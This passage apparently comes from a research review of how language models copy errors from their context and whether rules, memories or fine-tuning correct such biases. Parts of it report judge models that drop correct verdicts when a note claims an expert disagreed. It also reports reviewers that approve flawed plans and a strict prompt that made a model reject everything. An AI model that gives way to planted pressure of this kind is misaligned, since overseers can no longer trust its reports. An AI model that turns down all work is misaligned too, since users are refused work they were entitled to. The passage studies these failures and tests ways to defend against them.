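In Gumaan's results, the larger models within each family were less likely to repeat the failed call. In the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain rose from −23.9 nats at 135 million weights to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. This partly supports the objection that the tested models are mostly small and that a larger one would understand what "failed" or "do not use" means. But the larger models improved because they copied less, and the error message had no more influence on them than on the smaller ones. A straight-line projection puts the point where the harm disappears at about 38 billion weights. Leaving out a single model moves that estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises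 against relying on it.

The other studies give the reply less support. When Kwon and colleagues showed both models past attempts, GPT-5-mini improved on many more problems than the 4-billion-weight Qwen 3, but true rewards in particular helped each model on only two of 60 problems. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion weights, and Enkhbayar tested none with more than 3 billion.

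Stronger models do copy mistakes that aren't labeled as mistakes. Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier, and accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result provides little evidence about whether warnings help, because nothing in the conversation marked the answers as wrong.

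*Contextual Drag* comes closer to testing the reply. Its prompts included a wrong draft and an instruction to check it before solving the problem. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over hard problems from four mathematics contests.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 |
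| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |

The most capable models of late 2025 were much less affected, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro losing only two or three points. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen 3 lost about as much with 32 billion weights as with 8 billion. In a separate experiment, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues told the model that the draft was wrong and warned it not to copy the draft's answer, but accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. On number puzzles, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it.

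Reasoning before answering may matter more than model size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models were no better at resisting the influence of their own past errors over a long series of steps, but that Qwen 3 models resisted it fully with reasoning switched on. Reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem, since the models in *Contextual Drag* were also reasoning models.

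Understanding mistakes better may not be enough for a model to avoid them. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested separately whether models could identify unhelpful thoughts and whether they could recover from them. Large models were almost perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts were inserted into their own reasoning. When the inserted thoughts were short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

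## What changes when a rule replaces the example?

A written rule gives a model much less to copy than an example does, because it leaves out details such as the compliments in a good review or the text of a failed tool call. But whoever writes the rule has to decide what the model should learn from the example, and can get that wrong.

### Turning the review into a rule

The developer of the lenient reviewer can start by crossing out everything in the rejecting review that could change without changing the verdict. That removes the web text, the classifier, the four benchmarks, the two compliments, and the review's length and order. What remains is the unequal training, which suggests this rule:

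> Reject a proposal if it trains one model for three passes over its data and another for one pass.

Few other proposals have exactly this flaw, so the developer tries something broader:

> Reject a proposal if the models it compares get different amounts of training.

This would catch more flawed proposals, but it would also reject a sound proposal to test whether longer training helps, since that experiment has to vary the amount of training. Unequal training ruins the filtering proposal only because its hypothesis is about filtering. The rule therefore has to refer to the claim that the experiment is meant to test:

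> Reject a proposal if its planned comparison cannot separate the claimed cause from some other cause, however good the rest of the plan is.

This version states a condition and an action. The action matters because a model may identify a flaw and still approve the plan, as GPT-5.4 did with the plan that never measured efficiency. The words "however good the rest of the plan is" specify how much the flaw should count, which the example only implies by praising the benchmarks and then rejecting the plan.

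The rule also loses information. Three times as much training clearly matters and 1% more probably doesn't, but the rule sets no threshold between them. It makes no exception for a cheap pilot study that might be worth running despite a weak comparison. It also doesn't show how to find the other cause. The reviewer in the example needed some knowledge of machine learning to notice that extra passes over the data can raise a score by themselves. A broader rule leaves more of this work to the model. The Bayesian calculation, in which the rule beat the whole example, assumed that the model could apply the rule.

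### Full records and short lessons

Agent developers face the same choice when they decide what an agent should remember from past tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of recording a coding agent's experience. A trajectory kept every command and its output. A workflow kept only the commands that seemed reusable, along with their goal. A summary described what the agent had done and why it had succeeded or failed. An insight gave short, general advice without specific files or details.

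The agent, which ran on GPT-5-mini, received three of these memories at the start of each task. The memories always came from test sets other than the task's own. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts, over all six test sets and on three of them.

| Memory | All tasks | Terminal tasks | Scientific coding | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 31.5 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
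| Trajectories | 53.4 | 27.0 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 34.8 | 11.1 | 58.3 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 37.1 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 36.0 | 18.9 | 75.0 |

More general memories helped more on average, but the differences are small. Out of roughly 490 tasks, the agent solved about 18 more with insights than with no memory, and about five more with trajectories. Trajectories lowered its score on two of the test sets. One was the machine-learning set, where the scores are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the drop was probably a single task.

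In one of the failures, a trajectory from a house-price task contained a command with an option that the installed software didn't accept, and the resulting error message. The agent wrote that it would use this trajectory as a reference, followed its commands and ended with an error. In another case, the agent had an insight from the same test set, which was to inspect the evaluation code first and adapt to changes in software libraries, and it succeeded. These cases show how a detailed record can mislead an agent, but not how often, because Kim and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

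General advice can mislead too. Kim and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved without memories but failed with them. Sometimes advice about checking its work had made the agent too confident in superficial checks, or the agent had followed a habit that suited one kind of task when another kind required something different.

Gupta and colleagues' agent gained much more from trajectories than from rules, but most of its tasks used the same apps as the trajectories, so the details were still useful. Kim and colleagues removed that advantage by taking every memory from a different test set. A full trajectory probably helps most when the new task shares its details, while a rule probably helps most when only the general approach carries over.

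### Summaries of the wrong lesson

Those coding tasks tested a skill. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined something closer to a habit, the tendency to answer questions that have no valid answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or concern something that doesn't exist.

Tan and colleagues compared five kinds of memory in an agent that could search Wikipedia. For each question, the agent received two memories drawn from a set of 200 practice questions. A compact trajectory was a set of notes on one search, and an insight memory was a list of practical tips from it. A principle was a single sentence of strategy or caution. Success traces and workflows both described a successful search as numbered steps, but workflows were more general. In a separate condition, the agent had no memories and was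 instead given a rule written by people. It was instructed to decline if it couldn't give a valid answer, ask for missing information and point out false assumptions.

The table shows results on one set of questions. "Declined" is the percentage of unanswerable questions where the agent declined to answer or asked for clarification, and "correct" is the percentage of answerable questions it got right.

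| | DeepSeek-V3.2: declined | Correct | Qwen3-235B: declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or rule | 19.5 | 51.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| Compact trajectories | 33.0 | 51.8 | 23.8 | 48.2 |
| Insights | 27.2 | 50.8 | 21.2 | 48.2 |
| Principles | 31.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 | 49.8 |
| Success traces | 44.7 | 52.2 | 30.2 | 48.0 |
| Workflows | 60.8 | 50.2 | 30.8 | 50.2 |
| Rule written by people | 60.7 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 46.0 |

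One-sentence principles did no better than compact trajectories, so making a memory shorter and more abstract isn't enough. The samples printed in the paper suggest a reason. The sample principle advises the agent to check a concept's scientific basis if a search is inconclusive, and the sample insights are all search tips. None of them tells the agent when to decline. A model that summarises an example has to infer its lesson, just as a model that reads the example does, and it can settle on the wrong one. (This can't explain why workflows did so well, because the sample workflow doesn't mention declining either.)

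The human-written rule stated the right lesson and tripled how often both models declined, but it also made them worse at answering ordinary questions. The loss was larger on another set of questions, where DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 51.2%. Workflows improved DeepSeek-V3.2 almost as much as the rule did on the questions in the table, with little loss on ordinary questions, but they helped Qwen3-235B much less.

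Tan and colleagues also compared memories of successes with memories of failures, using a score that combines declining and accuracy. Compact trajectories worked better when drawn from successes. Principles drawn from failures scored slightly higher than those from successes, but the difference was unstable when both sets were the same size. Failures may be more useful when written as lessons than when kept as records, which would fit the finding that models copy failed attempts left in their prompts.

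Adding examples to a rule can also make it less effective. In an informal test, one practitioner had GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, correct the spelling of 480 shopping queries without changing brand names or splitting or joining words. Averaged over five runs, the model got 84.8% right with no guidance, 93.6% with examples, 96.5% with rules, and 94.3% with both. But the rule against splitting words came with an example of the forbidden change, "bunkbed" becoming "bunk bed". The model may have copied it, since wrongly split words were common among the errors that appeared only with the combined prompt. The lower score may therefore be due more to showing the model mistakes than to adding examples in general.

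### An instruction the model can carry out

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found that short instructions reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. They adapted a psychology experiment from 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes three more numbers, is told whether they fit, and guesses again, repeating this for 45 rounds.

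Suppose the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even, but the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. Testing 2, 4, 4 can't reveal the mistake because those numbers fit both rules, but testing 2, 4, 6 can because they fit only the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore divided the number of tests that didn't fit the model's own guess by the number that did. A low ratio indicates confirmation bias, at least when the hidden rules are broad, as most of theirs were.

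They tried two instructions on the models, both adapted from research on people. The "opposites" instruction was to pick a feature of the example before each test and try numbers with the opposite feature. The "two rules" instruction was to work out one rule for the numbers that fit and another for those that don't. Neither prompt contained a worked example of a good test. The table gives simple averages across models.

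| | No instruction | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning models: rules found (%) | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Six reasoning models: test ratio | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Five models without reasoning: rules found (%) | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Five models without reasoning: test ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the reasoning models alone. The reasoning models improved with both instructions. The models without reasoning gained a little from one and did worse with the other. They typically wrote about ten tokens per turn, which left little room to pick a feature, find its opposite and construct a test. They also started with less confirmation bias, as measured by the ratio, but found far fewer rules, so the ratio is only part of what matters.

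Jhaveri and colleagues also used the opposites instruction to create fine-tuning data. They ran Qwen3 models with the instruction and collected the models' proposed tests and reasoning. They then used LoRA to train models to produce the same output without the instruction. Each training set contained 72,000 turns. Models trained on their own output did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. The 8-billion-weight model nearly tripled its success rate when trained on the instructed output of the 32-billion-weight model, though some of that gain came from having a stronger teacher.

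Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In one, a model had to work out which objects switched on a machine, and by what rule. The trained models did better than the originals, but putting a version of the opposites instruction in the prompt worked better still. In another, the models had up to five more attempts at competition mathematics problems they had first got wrong. The trained 8-billion-weight model eventually solved 60% of the problems from one 2025 contest, against 33% for the original. The trained 32-billion-weight model solved 80%, against 73% for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

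### Telling the model what the labels mean

Sometimes a model appears biased because the prompt doesn't explain what the possible answers mean. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system that simulates how the public would react to a planned product or policy change, then recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They tested models on 50 real decisions, ten for each action, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what had happened.

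With the system's ordinary prompt, leading models chose "mitigate" far too often. This label means that the organisation kept its decision but added safeguards or concessions, while "segment" means that it ended up with different rules for different groups. Claude Sonnet 5 chose "mitigate" for 36 of the 50 cases. When Khedar and colleagues added a definition of each action and a line discouraging hedging, it did so for 16, and the other two leading models showed similar drops. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including for open models that Khedar and colleagues fine-tuned.

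| | Original model | With definitions | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 80 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 68 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 66 | – | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 56 | 58 | 62 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 36 | 60 | 68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46 | 48 | 6 | 24 |

The definitions raised the leading models' accuracy by 24 to 34 points. They seem to have helped because "mitigate" could mean almost any cautious response until the prompt defined it. Many of the decisions are famous, such as Apple's removal of the headphone jack from the iPhone 7, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 84% right in a later test that gave it only the definitions and the title of each decision. The models may therefore have remembered what happened and needed the definitions only to choose the right label, so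 the gains don't show that they became better at predicting public reactions. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped to assign the correct labels, which could have favoured it.

Most of the original open models gained little from the definitions, and Qwen3 8B got worse, though with 50 cases that drop could be due to chance. Llama 3 8B was the only one with a statistically significant gain.

The effect of fine-tuning ranged from a 44-point gain for Llama 3 8B to a 40-point loss for Qwen3 1.7B, which mostly stopped answering in the required format. Khedar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and definitions fix different failures, but their results for Qwen3 32B support a narrower claim. The fine-tuned version overused "mitigate" only slightly, choosing it 14 times. Its main problem was "segment", which it recognised in two of ten cases without the definitions and eight with them, so the definitions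 fixed that failure too. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by six points, which could be chance. It may have helped the model use the definitions, because they added 16 points after fine-tuning and only two before it, but the other open models show no consistent pattern of this kind.

Khedar and colleagues also tried to reduce overly gloomy verdicts directly by training the fine-tuned Qwen3 32B to prefer the better answer in each pair. It learned to rank the pairs almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the 50 decisions stayed at 62%.

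### "Don't be biased"

General warnings about bias are much weaker. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on pairs of software dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma had the same correct choice, but one contained a cue that might bias the answer, such as a remark that an option had worked well before. The study covered eight biases and measured the percentage of pairs in which the cue changed the model's decision.

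| Instruction | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9 |
| Reason step by step | 16.1 |
| Explain how the decision might be biased | 13.3 |
| Avoid the influence of any cognitive bias | 10.3 |
| "You are an unbiased software engineer" | 10.2 |
| Both of the anti-bias instructions | 8.3 |
| State and apply relevant best practices | 7.2 |
| Best practices and a warning to avoid bias | 6.3 |

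Combining the two anti-bias instructions significantly reduced bias across all eight biases taken together, but not for any single one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models more sensitive to the cues. In Jhaveri and colleagues' study, reasoning seems to have helped the models follow an instruction about what to test, but without such an instruction, a model may use its reasoning to justify the choice the cue suggests.

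The most effective prompts told the model to state the software engineering practices relevant to a dilemma and then use them to justify its decision. One such practice might be that security requirements take priority over speed. Combined with a warning to avoid bias, this instruction halved the overall rate of bias and significantly reduced six of the eight biases. The practices give the model a reason to choose one option over the other, which it doesn't get from being warned against a bad reason.

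This approach failed for hindsight bias, in which knowing how a decision turned out affects the judgement of whether it was sensible. The model had to write the best practices after reading about the outcome, so it could choose ones that made the outcome look predictable. Sensitivity to hindsight fell when Sovrano and colleagues supplied practices from the benchmark's own formal solutions, so rules can help with this bias, but the model can't be relied on to write them.

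The approach also had less effect on the most complex quarter of the dilemmas, where the rate fell from 17.0% to 12.2%, a change that could be due to chance. The measure counts only changed decisions, so a model that always picked the first option would score perfectly, and a lower rate doesn't by itself show that the models made better choices.

### A guard that also blocks good advice

A more specific warning can work better but still have a drawback. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that use tools to check whether another agent completed its task. They recorded each judge's verdict, then ran the judge again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, a judge reversed up to 40% of its correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

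In 67% of its harmful changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated about as thoroughly as before and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the verdict in the note instead. Like GPT-5.4, which approved a plan after noticing its flaw, it had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight.

Brown and colleagues tested four corrections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. The "guard" was a prompt instruction to treat any earlier review or stated outcome as possibly unreliable and to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The "learned skill" was a short guide based on the judge's past runs. The "evidence checklist" made the judge cite something it had observed for each requirement. The "second check" overturned any verdict of failure that cited no specific fault.

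| | Correct verdicts that the note made wrong (%) | Wrong verdicts that the note made right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18 | 30 |
| Guard | 5 | 12 |
| Learned skill | 8 | 13 |
| Evidence checklist | 16 | 19 |
| Second check | 16 | 29 |

The one-line guard prevented the largest number of harmful changes, slightly more than the longer guide did. But the note was true whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong, and the guard made the judge ignore many of those true notes too. Only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation, so many of the lost corrections had come from the judge simply deferring to a note that happened to be right.

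Whether the guard helps overall depends on how often the judge is right to begin with. If it is right on a share *p* of the tasks, the guard changes its accuracy by

0.13*p* − 0.18(1 − *p*),

because it prevents 13 percentage points of harmful changes and loses 18 points of helpful ones. The result is positive if *p* is above about 0.58. A judge that starts at 80% accuracy would gain about 7 points from the guard, while one that starts at 50% would lose 2 or 3. This assumes that every note contradicts the judge's first verdict, as in the experiment. Real reviewers would often agree with the judge, and their notes would be right more often on some tasks than on others.

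The results are also a best case for the guard, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. A developer who hasn't yet identified the source of a bias can't write such a specific line.

### Habits that a sentence can change

The instructions that worked best told the model what to do in a situation it could easily recognise. For example, every round of the number game includes a test, and an earlier reviewer's note is visible in the prompt. "Avoid cognitive bias" doesn't specify such a situation. To follow it, a model would have to notice that a cue was influencing its decision, which it tends not to do.

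Written instructions are less reliable when the right behaviour is a matter of degree. The rule for unanswerable questions made agents decline more often but answer ordinary questions less well, and the guard made a judge ignore good notes along with bad ones. Ho and colleagues' strict prompt led GPT-5.4 to reject everything. Each instruction changed the model's behaviour in the right direction but didn't set a clear enough limit. The rule about planned comparisons is safer in this respect because it applies only to proposals with a particular flaw, although it still doesn't specify how serious the flaw has to be.

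A rule also can't help much if the model is unable to apply it. The developer can check this by asking the lenient reviewer to list a plan's flaws before giving a verdict. If the reviewer lists the unequal training and still approves the plan, it has given the flaw too little weight, and a one-sentence rule may be enough to change that. If the reviewer never lists the unequal training, a rule against such plans will probably achieve little, because the reviewer first has to learn to recognise the flaw. That may take varied examples or further training.

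## Does fine-tuning correct biases that prompts leave in place?

In several studies, supervised fine-tuning reduced or eliminated a bias that had persisted despite a written instruction. But the training data usually contained hundreds or thousands of correct answers, while the prompt contained a sentence or two. Fine-tuning may have worked better because it changed the model's weights or because it gave the model more information, and the results of most of these studies fit either explanation.

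### What fine-tuning optimises

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*. For one training example, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x* is the input, such as a proposal, and *y* is the target answer, such as a good review of it, made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the input and the earlier target tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or more. A token adds more to the loss the less likely the model rates it, and adds nothing if the model is certain of it. If the lenient reviewer gives "reject" a probability of 10% after "Verdict:", that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, it adds only 0.1.

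Σₜ sums over all the tokens of the target, and training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The sum excludes the input, so flawed proposals are safe to use as training inputs.

The fine-tuning loss weights every token of the target equally. The review rejecting the web-filtering proposal has about 40 words, and only one is the verdict. Training on that review alone would teach the model to give the compliments as well as the rejection, just as a raw example in a prompt might. More examples help only if they differ in the right ways.

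A much simplified reviewer illustrates this. Suppose it reaches its verdict by adding up weights for the features of a proposal, such as having an unfair comparison or being about language models. A training step then changes the weight of each feature in proportion to

Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

For proposal *i*, *f*ᵢ is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, *r*ᵢ is 1 if the target review rejects it and 0 if the review approves it, and *p*ᵢ is the reviewer's current probability of rejecting it. Suppose *p*ᵢ is 0.5 for every proposal. If the filtering proposal is the only training example, training pushes its unfair comparison and its subject towards rejection by 0.5 each.

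Now suppose the examples are 100 rejections of proposals with unfair comparisons and 100 approvals of sound proposals. Half of each group is about language models. The unfair comparison gets a push of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The subject gets 50 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 0, so it no longer affects the verdict.

A feature cancels out like this only if it is equally common among rejections and approvals. If the flawed proposals are longer, the model may learn a length bias like the one in Schoch and Ji's study. If every target review opens with compliments, the model will learn to do the same.

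A prompt with 200 varied examples would also make it clear that the subject doesn't matter. So the advantage so far comes from having many varied examples, not from changing the weights. Fine-tuning on them does take less computation per proposal, because the model doesn't have to reread the examples each time.

### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. Each example was a pair of whole numbers below 100 with a made-up label, "Baz" or "Rud", which depended on which side of a straight line the pair fell when plotted on a grid. They gave the model up to 200 examples of each class, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

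Prompting with examples and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but they led to different errors. The prompted model tended to classify pairs by which number was larger, even when the line separating the classes had a different slope. Traces of this preference remained with 200 examples per class. The preference was weaker after fine-tuning. The prompted model also picked up patterns in the order of the examples. When the two classes strictly alternated, it gave every new pair the same label, regardless of the numbers.

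Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for different inputs. After fine-tuning, this activity collapsed by the middle layers into two opposite clusters, one for each label, so that inputs with the same label became very similar whatever their numbers were. With the examples in the prompt, the activity reflected the particular numbers throughout the layers. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the collapse, but the result still resembled ordinary fine-tuning more than prompting.

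The collapse might explain why some earlier studies found that models generalise less well from a few examples in training than from the same examples in a prompt. If fine-tuning removes details that don't matter for the training labels, the model may lack them for a new task that depends on them. For instance, a reviewer fine-tuned on a few unfair comparisons might become less sensitive to other flaws. This explanation is speculative because fine-tuning did not generalise worse in Confavreux and colleagues' own task, their evidence about internal activity is correlational, and other earlier studies found that fine-tuning generalises better.

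The weaker pull is more encouraging for correcting habits, which are also preferences from a model's earlier training. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken a habit more than putting the same examples in a prompt would. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because nobody was trying to correct the model's preference for comparing numbers.

### Forecasts that follow the latest change

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* found a large difference between prompting and training, but it did not give them the same information. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B the last 40 values of an artificial series and asked it to forecast the next two. Each series followed the rule

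*x*ₜ = ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is random noise that averages zero and ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, past values are no help in predicting the future and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value.

The model forecast each value twice, first from two steps away and then from one step away, after seeing one more value. The difference between the two forecasts is the *revision*. The researchers then fitted the equation

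actual value − latest forecast = *a* + *b* × revision.

If the model uses new information well, its revisions don't predict its remaining errors, so *b* is zero. A negative *b* means that it overreacts. For example, if *b* is −0.456, then raising a forecast by 10 tends to leave it about 4.6 too high.

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model it was a "sophisticated rational investor". The other defined extrapolation bias as the tendency to assume that recent trends will continue, and told the model to avoid it. The table shows *b* for each version.

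| ρ | No correction | "Rational investor" | Warning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Telling the model to be a rational investor made almost no difference. The warning reduced overreaction, roughly halving *b* when ρ was 0.8 but cutting it by only 4% when ρ was 0, where the bias was worst. Overreaction was still statistically significant in every row with either prompt, but in no row after fine-tuning.

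A small bias may remain after fine-tuning. All six estimates for the fine-tuned model are slightly negative, and the one for ρ = 0 is so imprecise that the true value could be as low as about −0.17. The measure can also miss errors. When ρ was 0, the fine-tuned model's one-step forecasts were mostly close to 0, as they should have been, but its median two-step forecast was about 10.

The researchers conclude that the bias is stored in the weights and has to be corrected there. But the fine-tuned model had trained on about 30,000 examples, each with the best possible forecast as its target. These examples came from the same kind of process as the test series, with the same six values of ρ, so the model could learn that such series tend to return to zero. The warning didn't include this fact, and neither prompt included a correct forecast. A prompt that gave the formula or showed some good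 forecasts might have worked much better.

The second test used real monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The model received each company's returns for the past 12 months, without names or dates, and forecast the next month's return. If the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the original model's forecast was 3.9 points higher. The rational-investor prompt raised this to 4.3 points and the warning lowered it to 2.3. After fine-tuning on returns from 2001 to 2011, the model's forecasts for 2016 to 2024 were instead 1.2 points lower when the latest return was 10 points higher.

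Real returns also tended to reverse in the test period, but only by about 0.5 points, so the fine-tuned model probably overcorrected. It also became too optimistic, with an average forecast of 2.9% a month, while the original model's average had matched the actual 1.1%. Its forecasts went from negatively to positively related to actual returns, but they explained only about 0.1% of the variation left after allowing for differences between companies and months. Training had again given the model something the prompts lacked, in this case 11 years of evidence about what usually follows a good month.

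### New tools, old names

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, come closer to separating the two explanations because they trained the same model on different data. They studied tool schemas, which list the functions an agent can call, with their names and inputs. Developers can offer the same actions through many schemas, and an agent that has learned a task should do equally well with all of them. Liu and colleagues call systematic differences in performance between schemas *schema bias*. Across 11 models, success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on the schema.

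They tested several corrections on Qwen3-4B, which had particular trouble with three schemas:

- The *merged* schema combined all the functions for a subject into one tool, and the agent had to name the operation it wanted.
- The *transaction* schema required the agent to open a transaction, enter each input in a separate call and then confirm.
- The *look-up* schema required the agent to look up the names of functions and inputs before using them.

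One correction was a short instruction explaining how the current schema worked. Another was a decoding constraint that prevented the model from writing a first call that didn't fit the schema. Liu and colleagues also used two kinds of training, both on the same 2,000 requests. Supervised fine-tuning used correct sequences of calls. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted the requests itself and was rewarded for completing them. The training data used either the ordinary schema alone or a mix of seven schemas, including the ordinary one and all three difficult ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

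| Correction | Ordinary | Merged | Transaction | Look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 36 | 28 | 7 |
| Instruction | – | 64 | 34 | 52 |
| Decoding constraint | 77 | 65 | 17 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary schema | 79 | 47 | 18 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning, mixture | 69 | 70 | 51 | 74 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary schema | 82 | 47 | 30 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixture | 81 | 79 | 62 | 75 |

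Changing the weights wasn't enough by itself. Fine-tuning on the ordinary schema, with the same 2,000 requests used for the mixture, improved results only on the merged schema and worsened them on the other two. In many of the original failures, the model chose the right action but called it by its name in the ordinary schema. When Liu and colleagues ran such calls instead of rejecting them, success with the merged schema rose by 38 points. Training on the ordinary schema gives the model more practice with the old names and none with the new conventions.

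Training on the mixture corrected the bias for the schemas it contained. Fine-tuning on it also lowered performance with the ordinary schema, but reinforcement learning did not. In a separate fine-tuning test, success rose by 8.8 points on new combinations of the changes used in training but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of change.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's performance with a schema only if the data include that schema, but one of their results is an exception. Fine-tuning on the transaction schema alone raised success with the merged schema from 37% to 75% and with the look-up schema from 7% to 35%. Perhaps practice with one unfamiliar schema made the model follow the definitions more closely.

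The wording of the training data also mattered. Fine-tuning on 500 requests in colloquial language gave an average success rate of 68% across ten schemas, compared with 61% for 4,000 requests written from templates. This fits the idea that varied examples reduce the influence of incidental features. But a language model had also reworded the test requests, so the colloquial training requests may have worked better because they were more like the test requests.

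With the merged and look-up schemas, missing information explains much of the problem, since a short instruction corrected a large part of it. With the transaction schema, though, the untrained model followed the procedure in 97% of single-operation tests even without an instruction. When given an instruction that covered the whole procedure, it still completed only 34% of full tasks, compared with 51% after fine-tuning on the mixture and 62% after reinforcement learning. The model seems to have been able to follow the procedure but failed to keep following it through a longer task, so training probably helped more by giving it practice than by adding new information. Liu and colleagues didn't put a worked example of a full task in the prompt, which might also have helped.

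During reinforcement learning, the model also learned from having invalid calls rejected, which gave it information that no prompt contained. In one set of runs, Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the transaction schema and tested it on the look-up schema. It completed 49% of tasks if the software had rejected invalid calls during training, with or without an explanation, but only 8% if the software had run them anyway.

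### Choosing a job applicant

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the best of several research papers, products or job applicants. They then added an irrelevant reason to choose one of the weaker options, such as a recommendation from a chief executive or a claim that thousands of people had bought the product.

A written correction tested on GPT-4o warned the model about possible biases and told it to put the quality of the options first. In nine tests with especially harmful appeals, this reduced the average loss of accuracy from 11.5 points to 3.0.

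The fine-tuning experiments used two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. The training data came from 50 hiring decisions, and the test used 150 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasoning for the training targets, explaining why the best applicant was better and, where there was an appeal, why it should not count. The table gives percentages, averaged over four kinds of appeal.

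| | Qwen: original | Fine-tuned | DeepSeek: original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an appeal | 67.0 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Accuracy with an appeal | 64.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 |
| Choices that the appeal left unchanged | 69.2 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Fine-tuning made both models more accurate when there was an appeal. But Qwen also improved by almost 6 points when there was none, so more than half of its gain may have come from judging applicants better in general. Fine-tuning hardly changed how often the models stuck to their original choice, whereas the prompt raised that rate from 87.0% to 95.7% for GPT-4o. The measure is noisy because the models chose with some randomness and would have changed some answers anyway.

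These results don't show that the prompt is the better method, since GPT-4o is a different model and was less easily swayed to begin with. Nor are they evidence that fine-tuning corrects a bias that a prompt leaves in place, because Tang and colleagues didn't report how the two smaller models responded to the warning. The fine-tuning data also contained more information than the warning, including written arguments against the kinds of appeal used in the test.

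### Answers that sound spoken

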